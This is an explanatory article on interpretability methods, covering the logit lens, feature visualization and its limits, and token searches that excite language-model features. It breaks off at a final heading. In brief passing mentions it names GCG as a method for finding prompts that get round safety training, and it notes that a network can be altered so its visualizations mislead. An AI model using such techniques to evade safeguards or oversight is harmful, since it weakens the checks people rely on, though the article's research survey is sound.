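# Reading Hidden Representations by Projecting Them into Input or Output Space

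## What does it mean to read a hidden representation?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the intermediate results between layers are numbers. Researchers call the numbers at one layer a hidden state, or activation. In a large language model, each piece of the text has a hidden state made up of thousands of numbers, none of them labeled. Reading a hidden state means converting it into something a person can understand, such as an image, a ranked list of words or a sentence. The result is called a readout.

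This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the modern effort to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 inspected the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. In 2017, Olah and colleagues studied feature visualization, which uses optimization to build an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Meanwhile, others studied networks that process language. In 2015 and 2016, Karpathy, Li and their colleagues inspected individual neurons in recurrent networks, which process a text one step at a time, and found some that tracked quotes, brackets or line lengths. Other researchers trained classifiers to recover properties such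 as sentence length from a layer's activations. In 2020, a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which takes the matrix that produces a language model's final output and applies it to the middle layers as well.

### From a prompt to a prediction

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues it with "8". The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model presumably has to identify the animal as a spider before it can give the number of legs. An unspoken step like this is called an intermediate concept, and much of the interest in reading hidden states comes from hoping to see such steps.

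The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may take several. The model then looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Older transformers also add a vector for each token's position here. Most current ones incorporate position later, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods.

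Each token position now has its own vector, which passes through a stack of blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 12 to 96 or more as the usual depth. A block has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, and in a model that generates text from left to right it moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. The second part, a small feedforward network or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state on entry to block $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling inside the block,

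$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. The state at any layer is therefore the original embedding plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

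This additive structure makes it reasonable to try the model's output matrix on a middle layer, because the middle state and the final state have the same length and share many of the same terms. But an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to write to. Their contributions overlap, and any short readout shows only a small part of a very large sum.

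After the last block, the model needs only the vector at the final position, the one for "is", to predict what comes next. First it normalizes that vector. Layer normalization, a common version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each entry by amounts the model learned in training. Next comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $w_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. The inner product of that row with the normalized state is the token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

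$$z_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}.$$

If the vocabulary held only "8", "6" and "red", with logits 5, 3 and 0, softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006.

The unembedding matrix is built to predict the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't reverse the embedding, which would mean recovering the token a vector stands for. If every layer were removed and the two matrices were connected directly, the best they could do would be to predict which token tends to follow the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack". So when a word ranks high in a readout that uses the unembedding matrix, the first explanation to consider is that the model is about to output that word.

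Image networks differ in ways that affect how one can read them. A convolutional classifier such as AlexNet consists of layers of units. A unit is either a single neuron or a channel, which is the response of one filter across the whole image. The layers usually differ in size and layout, so the final layer's matrix does not fit the earlier ones. Even ResNets, the image networks most like transformers, apply nonlinear functions to their running total. Image classifiers also have no vocabulary, only a set of category scores at the end. The obvious way to read a unit in the middle is to find what kind of picture activates it.

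### A state on one input, or a direction across all of them

The word "representation" can refer to two different things. One is the state at a particular layer and position on a particular input. An example is the vector at "is" after block 20, which changes with the prompt.

The other object is the same for every input. It may be a unit or, more generally, a direction, which is a vector in activation space that researchers take as a candidate for one concept or function. One reason to prefer directions is that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Another is that the separate entries of the residual stream have no special status, since rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A common source of directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild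 activations from a few active parts at a time. Each part, called an SAE feature, has a direction.

The same arithmetic applies to activations and weights, which makes them easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues list four things that people multiply by the unembedding matrix: the residual stream, the output of an attention head, the weights through which a neuron writes to the stream, and SAE features. Projecting the residual stream suggests which words the model favours at one point in one text, and the result can be accurate without telling us anything about the next prompt. Projecting a neuron's weights may return a cluster such as "press", "news" and "media". The claim is then that the neuron promotes these words whenever it fires, which needs checking on many inputs.

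### What excites it, and what it makes the model output

A direction or unit also has an input side, the texts or images that activate it, and an output side, the tokens it makes more or less likely. In an MLP neuron, one set of weights determines which states make the neuron fire and a separate set determines the vector it then adds to the residual stream, so the two sides don't have to match.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying the feature turns the model's output towards war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes "war" in settings where the phrase might be "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who had looked only at the activating texts would have labelled it "business competition"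 and would not have expected the effect of amplifying it.

They then checked how often this matters, using about 12,000 neurons and SAE features from four language models. A language model described each feature's input side from the texts that activated it most, and its output side from one of two token lists. One list came from multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix. The other held the tokens whose logits changed most when the researchers set the feature to a high value on 32 random snippets of text.

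Each description was then tested in two ways. In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge model was given three batches of text, one generated with the feature amplified and two with other features amplified. It had to pick the batch that fitted the description, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

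Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, while descriptions from the unembedding matrix did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, against 71.2% for those from the unembedding matrix. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, descriptions from the unembedding matrix passed the output test 56.5% of the time, against 49.2% for those from activating texts. Combining the sources generally worked better than using any one alone. Neither test is very demanding, and a score of 56.5% on a three-way choice leaves a lot unexplained. But the gap between input and output results appears in all four models, so it seems safe to conclude that a description of what activates a neuron or feature is weak evidence about its effect on the output, and vice versa.

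These two distinctions let us classify the main techniques, two of which still need defining. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a hidden state to change what the model does, and decoding one means finding which words it promotes. A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and describes it in words.

| Technique | What it reads | Where it projects | Readout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
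| Feature visualization | A unit or direction | Input space | An image or text that excites it |
| Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses | Mainly a state on one input | Output space | A ranked list of tokens |
| Steering-vector decoding | A direction | Output space | A ranked list of tokens |
| Verbalizers | Mainly a state on one input | Output space of the describing model | One or more sentences |

The tuned and Jacobian lenses are variants of the logit lens that first correct for the difference between a middle layer and the last one. Verbalizers are the hardest to fit into this scheme. A language model generates their sentences, but Barez and colleagues note that a verbalizer may in effect reconstruct the original input text from the activation and then describe that text.

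Four measures recur in tests of these techniques:

- **Token rank** is a token's place when one sorts the whole vocabulary by score, with rank 1 at the top.
- **KL divergence** measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$. It equals $\sum_t p_t \log(p_t/q_t)$ and is zero only when the two are identical.
- **Perplexity** is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 matches the uncertainty of an even choice among ten tokens.
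- **Cosine similarity** compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

### Present, readable, used

Information is present in a hidden state if some procedure could recover it from the numbers. It is readable by a given tool if that tool reveals it. The model uses the information if it affects the output. In the prompt about webs, all three hold for "spider". The Jacobian lens lists the word at intermediate layers, and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant", the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

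The three do not always occur together, as the same researchers found with a line-breaking task. They gave the model short passages whose lines broke at a regular width. When the model continued a passage, it broke its own lines at roughly the right column, which would be hard to do without some running count of characters. Yet the Jacobian lens showed no number tokens anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked for the count, the model answered "46", and number tokens appeared in the lens at twenty positions. They then replaced the lens directions for the forties with those for the sixties. This changed the stated count to "65", but the same replacement during the continuation task did not move the line breaks. The pattern held across eleven passages. So when the model was continuing the text, it had and used a count that the lens could not read.

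A concept can also appear in the lens when the model doesn't use that direction for the task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" made the model name French as the language of the passage and give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Writing in Spanish requires some information about the language, so that information must be elsewhere in the state, outside the direction that the lens reads. This suggests that it makes much more sense to say a model "used" a particular direction in a particular task than to say it "used" a concept in general.

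Presence is the easiest of the three to establish. Researchers usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts some property of the input from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the property is recoverable, but Barez and colleagues caution that a state may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful enough probe may compute the property itself. Evidence of use has to come from an intervention, such as the swaps above or an ablation, in which researchers remove a direction and check whether the output changes. A change is evidence of use, but the lack of one is harder to interpret, because a second copy of the information or another route through the network may have preserved the behaviour.

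## What does an image built to excite a unit tell us?

Feature visualization works like training turned around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Researchers start with random noise, run it through the network and record the activation $f(x)$ of the unit they have chosen. If the unit is a channel, they usually take its average response over the whole image. They then compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which shows how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter. They nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat:

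$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. This procedure is called activation maximization, and it works for any network with a gradient that can be followed back to the input. Text is harder because tokens can't change by small amounts. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve. Different starting noise can therefore produce a different picture for the same unit.

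For a first-layer unit, the search recovers an exact picture of the unit's weights. Before its nonlinearity, the unit computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ holds the weights and $x$ is the image. The gradient is $w$ at every step, so the image drifts towards $w$, and the activation grows without limit as the image becomes more intense. *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) prevents this by requiring the image to have length 1. The best image is then $w/\lVert w \rVert$. Units in deeper layers depend nonlinearly on the pixels and generally have no such formula, so researchers have to search for the best image.

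A simpler way to find out what excites a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations. Neuroscientists long ago did something similar when they showed an animal many images and found cells that responded to edges at a particular angle. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, gives the example of a unit that fires on a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. Researchers often inspect only the nine photographs with the highest activations, and all nine may show just one of several things that excite the unit. The collection may also lack the image that would settle the question. An optimized image should in principle avoid this ambiguity, since a branch should appear only if it raises the activation.

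### What the penalties add

On deep networks, the plain version of the search usually produces high-frequency noise that excites the unit strongly and looks like nothing at all. Nothing in the objective favours gradual shading or neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which most photographs have. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, or regularizer, $R(x)$, which is larger for less natural images:

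$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between activating the unit and keeping the image natural. The search produces the noise again when $\lambda = 0$, while a very large $\lambda$ gives an image that satisfies the penalty but hardly depends on the unit.

Total variation is a typical penalty. It adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while a row that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. At each update, the search now adjusts the image to increase activation and reduce total variation, as *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes. This removes the noise, but it also penalizes fine stripes, even if the unit responds to them.

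Other regularizers change the search itself or restrict the images it can reach. Each one adds something to the picture that did not come from the unit:

| Regularizer | What it does | What it adds to the picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α-norm | Penalizes extreme pixel values | Moderate brightness and colour |
| Total variation | Penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels | Smooth areas and fewer edges |
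| Gaussian blur | Blurs the image during the search | Large shapes in place of fine detail |
| Jitter | Shifts the image by a few random pixels between steps | Patterns that still work after a small shift |
| Patch prior | Pulls small patches towards patches from real photographs | Realistic local texture |
| MaCo | Fixes how strong each spatial frequency is | The mix of coarse and fine detail in an average photograph |
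| Diffusion prior | Uses an image generator to keep the result realistic | Whole objects and scenes |

Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Magnitude-constrained optimization (MaCo), as described in *Back to the Baseline* (2025), fixes the magnitudes at the average of a dataset and adjusts only the phases. The search can therefore place edges and shapes, but it can't create noise by strengthening high frequencies. MaCo works on the largest vision models and is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies it to the summed activations of a group of neurons that contribute to one prediction.

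Diffusion priors shape the image most. If a unit responds to a bare curve, the image generator will tend to draw an object containing the curve, and a viewer may well conclude that the unit detects the object. Some of these methods also turn an image into a text prompt. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that this step inevitably loses information and proposes an alternative, EnergyDPS, that aims to avoid the loss.

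*I know it when I see it* (2017) calls regularization a "pre-interpretation", which seems about right, because someone has to choose the regularizer and its weight, often by judging whether the pictures look meaningful. In *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), the researchers tried several regularizers and settings for this reason. This is a sensible way to get a usable picture, but it makes a clear picture weaker evidence of a clear unit than it appears to be, since the researchers might have kept adjusting until the picture looked clear.

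### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009. Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* describes their result on a network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Neurons in early layers responded most strongly to lines and curves in particular positions, while neurons in late layers responded most strongly to entire digits.

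Photographs were harder, and much of the work over the following years went into regularizers. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) credits the α-norm to Simonyan et al. (2013) and four other regularizers to papers from 2015: blur (Yosinski et al.), total variation (Mahendran et al.), jitter (Mordvintsev et al.) and the patch prior (Wei et al.). It also addresses the problem that one neuron may respond to several kinds of image, while a single optimized picture shows only one of them.

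In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined many of these techniques into the method that most later studies use. OpenAI then published Microscope, a website with pictures of every unit in several networks. Much of this work concerned InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset. Fel and colleagues added MaCo in 2023.

### Do the images help people predict a unit?

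If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to predict which other images will excite the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1 with images made by the method of Olah and colleagues. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one channel, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it as little as possible. The participant then tried to pick which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, where one came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Guessing would be right half the time.

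In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and close to half the time with no references, so the synthetic images do contain information about the units. But accuracy was 92% with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

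A second experiment with 23 participants found a wider gap, 72% against 91%. When participants saw only a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Accuracy also didn't differ much between random channels and channels chosen for being easy to interpret, which is reassuring because critics had suspected that researchers were publishing only their best examples.

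One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how networks behave on natural images. This seems fair if the goal is to predict which photographs a unit will respond to, but less convincing if the goal is to learn which part of a photograph causes the response. The main advantage of synthetic images was supposed to be that they isolate this cause. In photographs, dog eyes and dog faces nearly always appear together, so a participant can match one dog photograph to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the eye or the face.

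Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether such images help people understand what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who has learned that the unit responds to a dog's eye should pick the copy in which the eye is visible.

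The study had 323 crowdworkers, and two of the authors also did every version of the task. Each crowdworker saw one type of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no references

Without references, people were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering a patch of empty sky rarely affects any unit. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images and 66% or 67% with each of the other types of reference. The two authors, who knew the task very well, showed the same pattern.

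The synthetic images helped a little, and everything else helped equally. These results show no sign of the special advantage in finding causes. Both studies used the 2017 method, and a later one might do better. But both also chose photographs for which the right answer should be as clear as possible, so accuracy would probably be lower for units' responses to more ordinary images.

### Do networks process these images like photographs?

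The human results could mean that people are bad at interpreting strange pictures, or that the pictures excite units in an unusual way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined the second possibility by following the images through InceptionV1 layer by layer.

They used units in the last layer because each one stands for a single ImageNet class, so there is no dispute about what it detects. For each class they built a visualization, ran it back through the network and recorded the activations at every layer. If the visualization for "cat" excites the cat unit for the same reasons that a photo of a cat does, it should also activate similar units in earlier layers, such as any that respond to paws or fur. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when two images put a layer's activations in roughly the same order. Two other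 measures gave the same results.

A raw correlation would be hard to interpret, since any two images have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made three comparisons at each layer $\ell$: two photographs of the same class ($s^{\text{same}}_\ell$), two photographs of different classes ($s^{\text{diff}}_\ell$), and a photograph with the visualization of its class ($s^{\text{vis}}_\ell$). They then rescaled the third so that the other two became 1 and 0:

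$$\text{score}_\ell = \frac{s^{\text{vis}}_\ell - s^{\text{diff}}_\ell}{s^{\text{same}}_\ell - s^{\text{diff}}_\ell}.$$

For example, if two cats correlated at 0.5, a cat and an airplane at 0.3, and a cat and the cat visualization at 0.32, the score would be 0.1.

Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0. In many of those layers, a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the cat visualization as to a photograph of an airplane or a pizza. The score rose only in the last third, and even there a high score doesn't prove that the same connections produced the activations. A mismatch in only the earliest layers would be harmless, since an abstract picture of a cat doesn't need the texture of a photograph, but this one continued into layers where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to parts of objects.

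Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which is somewhat broader than their experiment supports. A last-layer unit has the whole network between itself and the pixels, so an image could excite it in many unusual ways, and visualization might work better for units in earlier layers. The experiment also covered only one visualization method on one network. Still, it shows that an image can strongly excite a unit whose function is beyond doubt, even though most of the network processes that image quite differently from the things the unit is supposed to detect. If nobody knew the unit's function, this difference would be hard to notice.

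They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations change completely while its accuracy barely does.

### How much must one already know?

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what any improvement to the optimizer or regularizer can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that maps an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 to an activation between 0 and 1. They then assume a perfect visualization method, which finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with the activation values themselves, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. They ask how well someone with this information can predict the unit's activation on a new image.

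One strategy is always available, which is to guess the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range:

$$|f(x) - \text{guess}| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The main theorem states that, for a neural network, no rule for predicting a unit's activation from its visualizations can guarantee an error below half the unit's range. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same two images and values on which the rule is wrong by at least that much for some input. A further theorem shows that the visualizations can't guarantee a right answer even to an easier question, whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

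It helps to see how this happens with an image of only two pixels. Suppose someone knows that the unit is affine, meaning that it computes a weighted sum plus a constant, and that in fact

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a x_1 + (1-a) x_2, \qquad 0 < a < 1.$$

For every value of $a$, the lowest activation is 0, from an all-black image, and the highest is 1, from an all-white image. The visualizations are therefore identical for all these units. But an image whose first pixel is white and second is black has activation $a$, which might be 0.05 or 0.95. The visualizations don't show which pixel affects the unit more, which is presumably what one wanted to know. With a single pixel, the two extremes would be enough, because two points determine a straight line.

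The full list of results follows the same pattern:

| What one knows about the unit | Can the visualizations guarantee a good prediction? |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input dimension | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the rate is low |
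| It is affine with one input dimension, or constant | Yes |

Real units are far from the last row. But these are worst-case results, and they don't measure how often visualizations mislead. Participants in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues were right 82% of the time without any guarantee, and people usually look at several pictures and know something about what photographs contain. The theorems matter most to someone who needs assurance, such as an auditor who wants to rule out that a unit responds to anything else. A picture of the maximum gives very little information about weaker responses, and it may not show another feature that excites the unit to 70% of its maximum.

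### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization usually say that it suggests ideas, which researchers then have to test by other means. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding". Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise combining them with photographs from the dataset. They also suggest that anyone proposing a new method should run their layer-by-layer check on it.

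For this defence to work, the pictures have to suggest things that researchers would otherwise have missed. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives a good example. It applies feature visualization to latent diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. SAE feature 9984 was active on images so varied that nobody could find a shared concept by looking at them. Yet the optimized images consistently showed diagonal compositions, whatever the starting noise and at every stage of generation that the researchers tried. This suggests a specific claim, that the feature responds to diagonal compositions, which one could check by measuring the feature on pictures with and without diagonals.

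The method also does reasonably well where researchers know roughly what to expect. TRIBE v2 is a model that predicts how regions of the human brain respond to what a person sees. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), the researchers built images to raise the model's predicted response in each of seven visual regions, using the same settings for all of them. From area V1 to the later area V4, the patterns became larger and more complex, as neuroscientists would expect. The images for a face region contained face-like shapes, and those for a place region contained straight lines and corners. The images for a motion region had radial streaks, even though they were still images.

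The optimized face images produced a predicted response about four times as strong as a photograph of a real face did. They showed the right subject but were a poor guide to what a typical example looks like. Together with the human studies, this suggests trusting such images for a unit's rough topic but doubting their details.

### Why were InceptionV1's late layers so hard to read?

Even as a source of ideas, feature visualization seemed to fail on the later layers of InceptionV1. The pictures for many units there made no sense, and other units seemed to detect unrelated things. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. If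 that is true, pictures of single neurons will never make much sense, and researchers need to separate the concepts first. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) offers some support for this even in early layers. It reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features and found curve detectors that earlier work had missed.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for this network, although he and Olah had helped make the original case for it in 2020. He argued that the architecture overloaded the later layers and that weak interpretability tools made the result look worse than it was. His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When he first studied the network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He then added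 architectural improvements that later researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the reason neurons were hard to interpret, the smallest networks should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, he found that their neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese report on the essay, describes a more extreme version of this experiment, in which Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one covered curves and rings that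 had previously taken ten separate detectors for different angles.

ImageNet has many photographs of dogs and cats, and Leiphone explains that feature visualization tends to drift towards fur and whiskers because they easily raise a neuron's activation. Someone who takes the resulting image literally will conclude that the neuron detects animals. Cammarata's team tuned the regularization to keep the image close to the paths that real photographs take through the network, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron most. With these changes, they read the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the pointed fronts of cars excite it, and round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it.

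Keeping the image on natural paths is a direct response to the problem that Geirhos and colleagues found, but it also makes their check less useful. A method that steers its images along natural paths should score well on a test of whether they follow those paths, even if the images still mislead people. The constraint is also another regularizer, and it adds information from photographs to the image.

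The V-shape reading is plausible, but someone who already knows that a neuron responds to cats and cars can probably find something the two have in common. The reading would be more convincing if it predicted the neuron's response to images that weren't used to find it, such as plain V shapes at different angles. The 99–100% figure has the same problem, because it depends on how broad a description can be and still count as an interpretation. Cammarata himself warns against treating any single "cleanliness" score as precise.

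Earlier evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that architectural improvements took the last layer from almost unreadable to almost fully readable. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared a range of image networks in large experiments with human participants. Neither a larger model, more data, a different architecture nor a different training scheme made individual units easier to interpret. The two results could both be right if the difference comes mostly from Cammarata's newer tools, but then the architecture would explain less of the improvement.

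Other researchers were somewhat cautious. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article in which Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not see it as a significant update on the field as a whole. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Repeating the covered-square task with crowdworkers, using the redesigned network and the new pictures, could settle part of the dispute fairly cheaply, at least for image models.

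## Can text be built that excites a direction in a language model?

Tokens, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Researchers can compute the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to a token's embedding, but one step along it moves the embedding of "dog" to a point that belongs to no token. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) explain in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that replacing that point with the nearest real token doesn't help much, because the resulting text may barely activate the neuron.

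Searching directly over tokens guarantees real tokens, but it has the same problem as optimizing images without a regularizer. Almost all token sequences are nonsense, and a search that maximizes only the activation usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and several languages. Three methods can avoid this: finding the strongest examples in existing text, searching over tokens with a penalty for unlikely text, and training a language model to write the text.

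### Finding examples in a corpus

The simplest approach, as with photographs, is to run a large corpus of text through the model and keep the passages with the highest activations. These passages are readable because people wrote them, and one pass through the corpus covers thousands of directions. But the results depend on what text the corpus contains.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that the sentences that most excite a neuron can suggest a different meaning in each collection of text. The paper tested BERT, an early language model from Google, on four collections of sentences. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, it responded most to sentences in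 which characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had activated a neuron and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which there was no reason to expect would be meaningful. Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along any direction in one collection are likely to resemble each other. A larger and more varied corpus should reduce the problem, but a shared theme among the top examples is weak evidence that a direction represents that theme.

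### Searching over tokens

Gradients can still help a search over real tokens. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then replacing token $t_i$ with token $v$ changes the activation by roughly

$$g_i \cdot (e_v - e_{t_i}),$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of $v$. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The search then tries some of the most promising replacements, measures the true activation and keeps the best. This is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues developed in 2023 to find prompts that get round a model's safety training.

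Thompson and colleagues adapted it to look inside a model by adding a fluency penalty:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \log p(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i}).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability a language model gives each next token, so unlikely text lowers the total. Because the best $\lambda$ differs between neurons, the Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) algorithm keeps eight prompts at once, each with a different $\lambda$.

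One neuron in the open model Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and even the misspelling "exmaple". Odd combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases. This would be hard to learn from a corpus, because people rarely write such combinations. But the search was unreliable. Across 60 runs from different starting points, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and many prompts unrelated to examples produced activations of up to 5. When Thompson and colleagues searched for text that excited random directions and allowed only reasonably fluent prompts, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO, so most of the advantage of searching seems to come from text that nobody would write.

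In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) studied why these searches get stuck, using SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. They found the gradient noisy. The replacements it ranked highest improved the activation hardly more often than others did, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. ADAPT starts from prompts made of tokens that the model considers likely, and it develops several groups of prompts separately so that variants of one early success can't displace all the others. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of 486 features.

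They also tested whether the fluency penalty makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters scored prompts for 60 features, and adding the penalty to GCG made no clear difference. Prompts with higher activations got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. With images, by contrast, noise can excite a unit strongly. Perhaps a prompt that strongly activates a feature usually contains the words that the feature responds to, and a reader can spot them among the gibberish. However, the raters had already seen a description of each feature and real examples, which made their task easier than working out an unknown pattern.

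### Training a model to write the text

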